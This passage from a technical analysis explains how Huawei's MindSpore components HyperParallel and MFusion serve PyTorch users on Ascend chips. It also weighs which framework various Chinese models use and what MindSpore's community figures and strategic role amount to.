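Changing `"torch"` to `"mindspore"` makes the library use MindSpore's operators and communication functions. The sharding calls stay the same, but the setting does not translate the model, so an engineer still has to write it for the chosen framework or use something like MSAdapter. The developers supply separate example programs for PyTorch and MindSpore.

The memory saving is the same in both. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, stored as four-byte numbers, and the common Adam optimizer, which keeps two extra numbers for each parameter. In ordinary data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of all this. FSDP divides it by the number of chips:

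| Data | Full copy | Share on each of eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 GB | 4 GB |
| Gradients | 32 GB | 4 GB |
| Optimizer state | 64 GB | 8 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | 16 GB |

A full copy would not fit on an Ascend chip with 64 GB of memory, but an eighth of it would. Training needs more memory than that because it also stores activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

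A chip cannot calculate a layer's output from an eighth of its parameters, so the chips exchange their shares just before they reach the layer. Each chip then holds the whole layer until the calculation is done and discards the other chips' shares. If the example model has 32 equal layers, one layer's parameters take up 1 GB, which brings each chip's total to about 17 GB. On the backward pass, the chips gather each layer again and add up their gradients, and each chip keeps only its own share of the sum.

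The saving depends on how the programmer applies the function:

```
mesh = init_device_mesh(device_type="npu", mesh_shape=(8,))
for layer in model.layers:
    fully_shard(layer, mesh=mesh)
fully_shard(model, mesh=mesh)
```

The first line describes a row of eight chips. The loop marks each layer for separate gathering, and the last line handles the rest. Without the loop, the chips would gather all 32 GB of parameters at once, and each would need about 48 GB instead of 17 GB.

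FSDP saves memory but requires more communication. HyperParallel can reduce the resulting delay by fetching the next layer's parameters while the chip works on the current layer, though the chip then needs memory for more than one complete layer. Users can also arrange 16 chips as two groups of eight, each holding a complete set of shares. Each chip in the example would then hold 16 GB instead of 8 GB, but the frequent parameter exchanges could stay inside one server, where connections are faster.

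PyTorch users on Ascend already have FSDP2 through torch_npu, so a matching interface alone gives them little reason to switch to HyperParallel. Its extra features could give them one. For example, when a model uses low-precision numbers, HyperParallel can sum the sharded gradients at higher precision to reduce rounding errors.

HyperParallel 1.0, which MindSpore announced with version 2.10 in 2026, also speeds up training with Muon, an optimizer that needs whole parameter matrices. FSDP splits these matrices across chips, so the chips have to gather them again, and in a simple implementation every chip then repeats the same calculation. HyperParallel instead assigns different matrices to different chips and groups small matrices into batches. On 512 Ascend dies, these and other changes reduced the optimizer's computing time from 2,700 to 450 milliseconds for a model with hundreds of billions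 of parameters.

That sixfold gain applies only to the optimizer. Saving 2.25 seconds would shorten a full training step of 20 seconds by about 11%. The announcement does not specify whether the test used PyTorch or MindSpore. Some of HyperParallel's other features still depend on MindSpore. The activation-memory controls introduced in version 1.0 build on MindSpore 2.10's eager mode, and the automatic form of HyperOffload, HyperParallel's memory manager, uses MindSpore's compiler.

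### MFusion: MindSpore's operator fusion inside PyTorch

MFusion deals with the operators on each chip. MindSpore's developers had built up many rules for fusing operators on Ascend. To use these in PyTorch, they would have had to rewrite any that depended on MindSpore's internal representation, so they moved the rules into a separate component.

MFusion works inside PyTorch's Inductor. After `torch.compile` captures the model as a graph, Torch-MLIR converts it to MLIR, a format that many compilers share. MFusion then finds operators worth combining, replaces each group with a single custom operator, and returns the graph to Inductor. The usual Ascend back end handles everything else. According to the *mfusion* README, DVM (the default), AKG or Bisheng can generate the machine code for a fused group.

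MFusion first applies hand-written rules for common parts of language models, such as normalization layers and the functions between matrix multiplications. Some rules replace an operation with one that takes less computation. For example, MFusion rewrites a matrix multiplication as element-by-element multiplication, which suits the chip's vector unit, when there are no products to add together. This is the case when a column containing 2 and 3 is multiplied by a row containing 4 and 5, which gives the four products 8, 10, 12 and 15. MFusion leaves some operations unfused if fusion could change low-precision results.

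An automatic search then looks for other groups of operators to fuse, but it must avoid circular dependencies. For example, if operator A feeds B and both feed C, A and C can't be fused without B, because the fused operator would need B's result to finish, and B would need A's result to start.

MindSpore's developers tested MFusion on 34 networks from TorchBench, PyTorch's collection of benchmark models. They included only networks that passed accuracy checks on both Huawei's Atlas A2 training hardware and an Nvidia A100. For each network, they divided the speed-up on Ascend by the speed-up on the A100. The geometric mean of these ratios (an average in which 2 and 0.5 cancel out) was 1.20, and 23 of the 34 networks had a larger speed-up on Ascend.

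The result compares how much each chip gained from compilation, not how fast each chip was. These invented running times for one network would give the same ratio:

| Processor | Before compilation | After compilation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend | 120 ms | 60 ms | 2.00 |
| Nvidia A100 | 50 ms | 30 ms | 1.67 |

Dividing 2.00 by 1.67 gives 1.20, but the A100 is still twice as fast as Ascend after compilation, and even without compilation it is faster than Ascend with it. A compiler can save more time on a chip that loses a lot of time in eager mode, so a high ratio can partly reflect a slow starting point.

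The gains also varied widely. The developers highlighted six networks, whose ratios ranged from 1.15 for the image generator DCGAN to 4.46 for the language model BERT, with a geometric mean of 1.84. If these six are among the 34 networks and were measured the same way, the other 28 had a mean of only about 1.10.

The comparison also does not isolate MFusion's contribution, because Ascend's gain may come partly from the rest of the compiler. A more useful test for PyTorch users with Ascend chips would run the same networks through Inductor with and without MFusion.

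## Which framework Ascend developers use, and competing views of MindSpore's future

HyperParallel and MFusion let PyTorch users benefit from MindSpore's engineering without adopting MindSpore. Some developers use MindSpore itself, including the Chinese AI company Zhipu, which trained an image generator with it. But Huawei supplies PyTorch code for running several of its openPangu models, and some of the main training and serving tools for Ascend require PyTorch.

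### The frameworks behind particular models

Huawei's first large language models used MindSpore. In 2021 its researchers and their partners trained PanGu-α, which had up to 200 billion parameters, using MindSpore's automatic parallelism to divide the work among 2,048 Ascend 910 processors. PanGu-Σ, which followed in 2023, also used MindSpore and had about 1.1 trillion parameters. These models showed that MindSpore could handle very large jobs, but they are weak evidence of what Huawei would choose today, because torch_npu did not exist when PanGu-α appeared.

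The clearest recent case is Zhipu's GLM-Image, which was trained entirely on Ascend chips and MindSpore, according to MindSpore's report on the first quarter of 2026 (MindSpore, 2026). The model first predicts a coded version of the picture piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, and a second component turns the code into an image. To speed up training, MindSpore's developers fused operators, ran several streams of work in parallel and reorganised how eager mode sends operators to the chip. The last change suggests that MindSpore's showcase model was trained at least partly in eager mode, not only in graph mode.

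The framework used to train China Telecom's TeleChat3-105B is less certain. Judging by its full name, this mixture-of-experts model uses only about 4.7 billion of its 105 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). The same report describes the model as entirely home-grown and as a joint release with China Telecom's AI institute, but doesn't name the training framework. MindSpore is a reasonable guess given the partnership.

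Huawei's own openPangu-2.0 matters more as a signal to customers. According to 每日经济新闻's *华为：openPangu-2.0预训练、SFT代码和后训练RL代码正式开源* (2026), Huawei describes openPangu as a best-practice reference for using Ascend well. The larger version, Pro, has 505 billion parameters and uses 18 billion per token. Huawei trained it on Ascend with about 34 trillion tokens, as 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) reported in July. On 28 September the company published the model's training code in two packages, which TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) identifies as openPangu-2.0-Training and openPangu-2.0-RL.

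The second package handles reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, such as one in math or coding, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. 李 (2026), in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, reports that Huawei coordinates these steps with verl, an open-source library from ByteDance's cloud business, and modifies it at runtime to suit Ascend. According to its package page, verl works with software including FSDP and Megatron-LM for training, and vLLM and SGLang for generating answers. The first two are PyTorch software, and the other two normally run on PyTorch. Huawei's use of verl doesn't rule out MindSpore, which has substitutes or patches for much of this software, but PyTorch is the likelier foundation.

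It is harder to tell whether the pretraining package uses PyTorch or MindSpore. Li describes it as a unified framework with several forms of parallelism and custom operators, but doesn't mention either one. Huawei trained Pro with the Muon optimizer, and a June report from MindSpore (2026) describes HyperParallel's Muon speed-up as work on Pangu's optimizer, so MindSpore's developers probably contributed to openPangu-2.0's training. However, HyperParallel works with both PyTorch and MindSpore, so Huawei could have used either to train the model.

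The evidence is clearer for running earlier openPangu models. Instructions from Ascend (2025) for a 718-billion-parameter version call for PyTorch 2.1.0 and torch_npu, and show how to split the model across 32 chips in four machines. The README for openPangu-R-7B, a much smaller model, lists the same PyTorch version. These instructions show that Huawei expects users to have PyTorch, but they don't prove that it trained the models in PyTorch, because developers can convert a model's parameters from one framework to another after training.

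### What other Ascend tools require

Outside Huawei's own models, developers often choose a framework indirectly by choosing a tool. For instance, serving a language model on Ascend with vLLM requires PyTorch 2.10.0 and the matching torch_npu, according to the *Installation* page for vLLM's Ascend add-on. VeOmni, a library for training models that combine text with images or other media, moved its main version to the same PyTorch release in July 2026, according to its *Get Started with Ascend NPU*.

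Huawei's developers are adding more options of this kind. In April 2026 they released a plug-in for torchtitan, PyTorch's own library for training large models. Ascend's *torchtitan-npu* page lists fused operators, memory management and distributed training among the plug-in's features. For people who write custom operators in Triton, a language for programming AI chips, Triton-Ascend's *installation guide* lists five PyTorch versions, from 2.6.0 to 2.10. MindSpore 2.9 also accepts operators written in Triton for Ascend.

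Even for MindSpeed, which can also run on MindSpore, the version table from Ascend pairs every release with one or more PyTorch versions.

Installation requirements are a fair way to compare the frameworks because the same criterion applies to every tool. PyTorch is well ahead by this measure, although MindSpore has its own vLLM plug-in and is supported in SGLang. Installation requirements don't measure how heavily people use each tool, so one company training on thousands of chips with MindSpore could use more computing time than hundreds of small PyTorch projects.

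MindSpore's report for April 2026 provides some evidence of such large jobs (MindSpore, 2026). It describes assigning a program's threads to particular CPU cores so that they can send work to the NPUs without interruption. This improved performance by more than 20% for a production model at a scale of "4K", presumably about 4,000 chips. The report doesn't name the model or its owner.

### What MindSpore's community figures measure

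At MindSpore's summit in December 2025, its developers claimed more than 13 million downloads and over 52,000 contributors since 2020. The Chinese news site 环球网 also reported more than 3,100 industry applications, nearly 2,500 academic papers, and a ranking of first in China and second in the world. It did not say what the ranking was based on, so it can't be checked.

Thirteen million downloads over almost six years is roughly 190,000 a month. The number of users could be far smaller, because one person may install several versions and automated test systems often download a package each time they run. A cumulative total also never falls, even if users leave. A useful comparison with torch_npu would need downloads of both packages from the same sources over the same months.

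The contributor total is similarly hard to interpret, because it covers everyone MindSpore has counted since 2020 and the reports don't define a contribution. For the first quarter of 2026, MindSpore reported 78 members in its six active special interest groups. That figure is a better guide to the number of people regularly involved, though it may leave out employees and volunteers who contribute code without joining a group.

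Merged changes come closer to measuring current work, although one may correct a typing error and another may add a compiler.

| Period in 2026 | Merged changes | New lines of code | Issues submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,102 | over 459,000 | 310 |
| April | 959 | over 208,000 | 377 |
| May | 661 | over 512,000 | 460 |
| June | 1,073 | over 1,260,000 | 670 |

By these figures, MindSpore merged 2,693 changes in the second quarter, more than twice as many as in the first. But the developers may have changed what they count. Their running total of proposed changes rose by 12,600 in April, to 127,800, although they merged only 959 changes that month. They may have added older repositories to the total. The first-quarter figure also appears beside the activity of the special interest groups, so it may cover a narrower set of work than the monthly figures.

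A rise in merges or lines of code could also come from the same people producing more with AI coding tools. In June, MindSpore's developers reported that an AI-assisted process had cut the time to add one distributed operator from about nine hours to an hour and a half, with under ten minutes of human work. The merge and line counts show that MindSpore remains under active development, but not that it is gaining users. Comparing them with PyTorch's would require knowing that both projects count the same kinds of work.

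### Insurance against losing PyTorch

One explanation for Huawei's continued spending on MindSpore, inferred from the company's history, is that it protects Huawei if it ever loses access to PyTorch. After the Entity List decision in May 2019, new Huawei phones lost Google's app store and other Google services, and Huawei had to build its own replacements while its sales outside China suffered. A deep-learning framework takes years to develop and needs demanding users to expose its faults, so a company that waited for a cut-off before starting would be too late. On this view, models like GLM-Image keep MindSpore ready for use, and most researchers' preference for PyTorch matters little.

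However, PyTorch is much harder to take away from Huawei than Google's app store. The US Export Administration Regulations, which give the Entity List its force, exclude software that its owner has "published". Source code generally qualifies if anyone can download it from a public website and pass it on freely. The exclusion applies even if the person downloading it works for a company on the Entity List. Likewise, Huawei lost Google's proprietary apps and services but could still use Android's open-source code.

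PyTorch's licence also offers protection. It lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code if they keep the copyright notice and licence terms, and it has no clause for withdrawing that permission from a particular company. The US government could try to narrow the exclusion for published software, but it couldn't recall the copies already in China. Such a rule would also face a legal challenge, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

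Washington could more easily disrupt Huawei's relationship with the people who develop PyTorch. The export exclusion covers published code, but an American company could still need a licence to give Huawei private technical help or unpublished software. If the Treasury Department imposed full financial sanctions on Huawei, which go further than the Entity List, the PyTorch Foundation would probably have to end its membership. Linux kernel maintainers similarly removed about a dozen developers with Russian ties from the project's official list of maintainers in October 2024, citing compliance requirements, though the code remained public.

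Hardware is another weak point. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate export rules, because they had probably been made with American technology without the required authorisation. An American company might therefore hesitate to run Ascend machines for PyTorch's tests. PyTorch's relay reduces this problem by letting Huawei run the tests itself, but Huawei could also lose its connection to the relay.

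Losing access to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts PyTorch's code, would be inconvenient but manageable. Huawei already publishes much of its Ascend software on GitCode, a Chinese hosting site, and could keep a copy of PyTorch there.

A private copy of PyTorch (a fork) would be better insurance for most customers than MindSpore. Their existing programs would continue to run, and torch_npu would need little change at first. Huawei has done this before, since its first PyTorch support for Ascend used a patched copy. As long as PyTorch remained public, Huawei could bring in later improvements. Maintaining the fork would take more work as the two versions diverged, but moving to MindSpore would require customers to rewrite or adapt their programs immediately.

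MindSpore would still help in such a crisis, because Huawei would have engineers who know how to build compilers, automatic differentiation and distributed training, and they could maintain the fork. Some Chinese buyers may also have political reasons to want a framework whose development Chinese organisations control, and a fork of an American project might not satisfy them. MindSpore therefore protects against losing expertise or influence, but it is an expensive way to guard against losing PyTorch's code, which is fairly unlikely to happen.

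### Displacement by PyTorch

A second inference is that PyTorch has already become the dominant framework on Ascend, and that MindSpore survives mainly in state-backed and scientific projects. The installation requirements and Huawei's PyTorch instructions for openPangu support this, as does the way Huawei makes money. At a company conference on 17 September 2026, Wang Tao, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that computing power was the core of Huawei's AI strategy and that the company would earn its revenue from hardware. Li's report of the speech adds that Huawei would support native training of mainstream models and welcome many different models on its chips.

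If Huawei earns its money from the chip, it has little commercial reason to make PyTorch customers switch frameworks. It also has limited direct control over their choice. Yu Chengdong, the Huawei executive who introduced openPangu-2.0 in June, said much of the company's computing power went to other Chinese companies and that it kept only a limited amount for itself, according to IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026).

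Many of the users MindSpore advertises fit the proposed niche. At the December summit, the chief scientist of the state-owned aircraft maker COMAC presented a wing-design assistant built on MindSpore. China Merchants Bank, whose largest shareholder is a state-owned group, said it had trained a language model with tens of billions of parameters and used it for more than 100 tasks, including answering questions and sorting complaints. In an automated laboratory, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China use a model of the forces between atoms that was trained with MindSpore. MindSpore's developers also adapted Protenix, an open-source model that predicts protein structures, and raised the maximum sequence length it could train on from 64 to 768.

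But a list of advertised users can't show who is missing from it, and this one includes commercial AI companies. Zhipu sells models to businesses and consumers. It has its own reasons to value a Chinese system, since the US put it on the Entity List in January 2025, but that doesn't make it a state project. Liu Zhiyuan, co-founder of the AI company ModelBest, spoke at the same summit about the MiniCPM series of small models. 环球网 reported that his team had developed the series with MindSpore.

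The view that PyTorch is displacing MindSpore therefore overstates how narrow MindSpore's use has become. It is more convincing as a claim about the default, because a developer new to Ascend will usually encounter PyTorch first and need a particular reason to choose MindSpore, such as Huawei's engineering help or a feature only MindSpore has.

### A source of components for either framework

MindSpore's own developers have proposed a different role for their work, as support for PyTorch and other outside software. At a Huawei developer conference on 22 May 2026, the MindSpore team presented HyperParallel and AKG, MindSpore's operator compiler, in the same session where Huawei launched its Ascend for PyTorch community. MindSpore's report for May describes both components as serving this supporting role (MindSpore, 2026).

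Users of LlamaFactory, a popular tool for adapting language models to new tasks, can turn on HyperParallel with one line of configuration. The developers report that HyperParallel trains models with hundreds of billions of parameters on Ascend about 10% faster than Megatron-based software and uses 5% to 10% less memory. Because turning it on takes so little work, users might well try it even if they would never rewrite a program for a 10% gain.

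DVM, MFusion's default compiler for fused operators, also works with either framework. MindSpore's developers made it with two Chinese universities. Ordinary compilers produce machine code for the chip, which can take too long when the input size keeps changing. DVM produces a shorter set of instructions, which a small program on the NPU interprets at run time. On layer normalization, a common operation in language models, DVM was 11.77 times as fast as PyTorch's Inductor compiler. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is a better guide to what a user would notice, and there the speedup was 1.07 to 1.21 times.

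This role explains more of Huawei's recent conduct than the other two do, including its support for both frameworks. It gives MindSpore's engineers a way to reach the larger group of PyTorch users. It also suits a chip seller, because a faster component makes Ascend more attractive whichever framework the customer prefers.

MindSpore's developers still aim to do more than supply parts. The May report ends with the goal of making MindSpore the preferred framework for AI innovation, and the team has continued to release full versions of it. At the December summit, Xie Guilei, president of Huawei's central software institute, promised to keep developing MindSpore for hardware ranging from supernodes to small devices.

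The components also compete with other Huawei software. The torchtitan plug-in has its own operator fusion, memory management and parallel training, none of which require MindSpore. If PyTorch-based tools like this one match HyperParallel and DVM, Huawei will have less reason to keep developing the same techniques in MindSpore as well.
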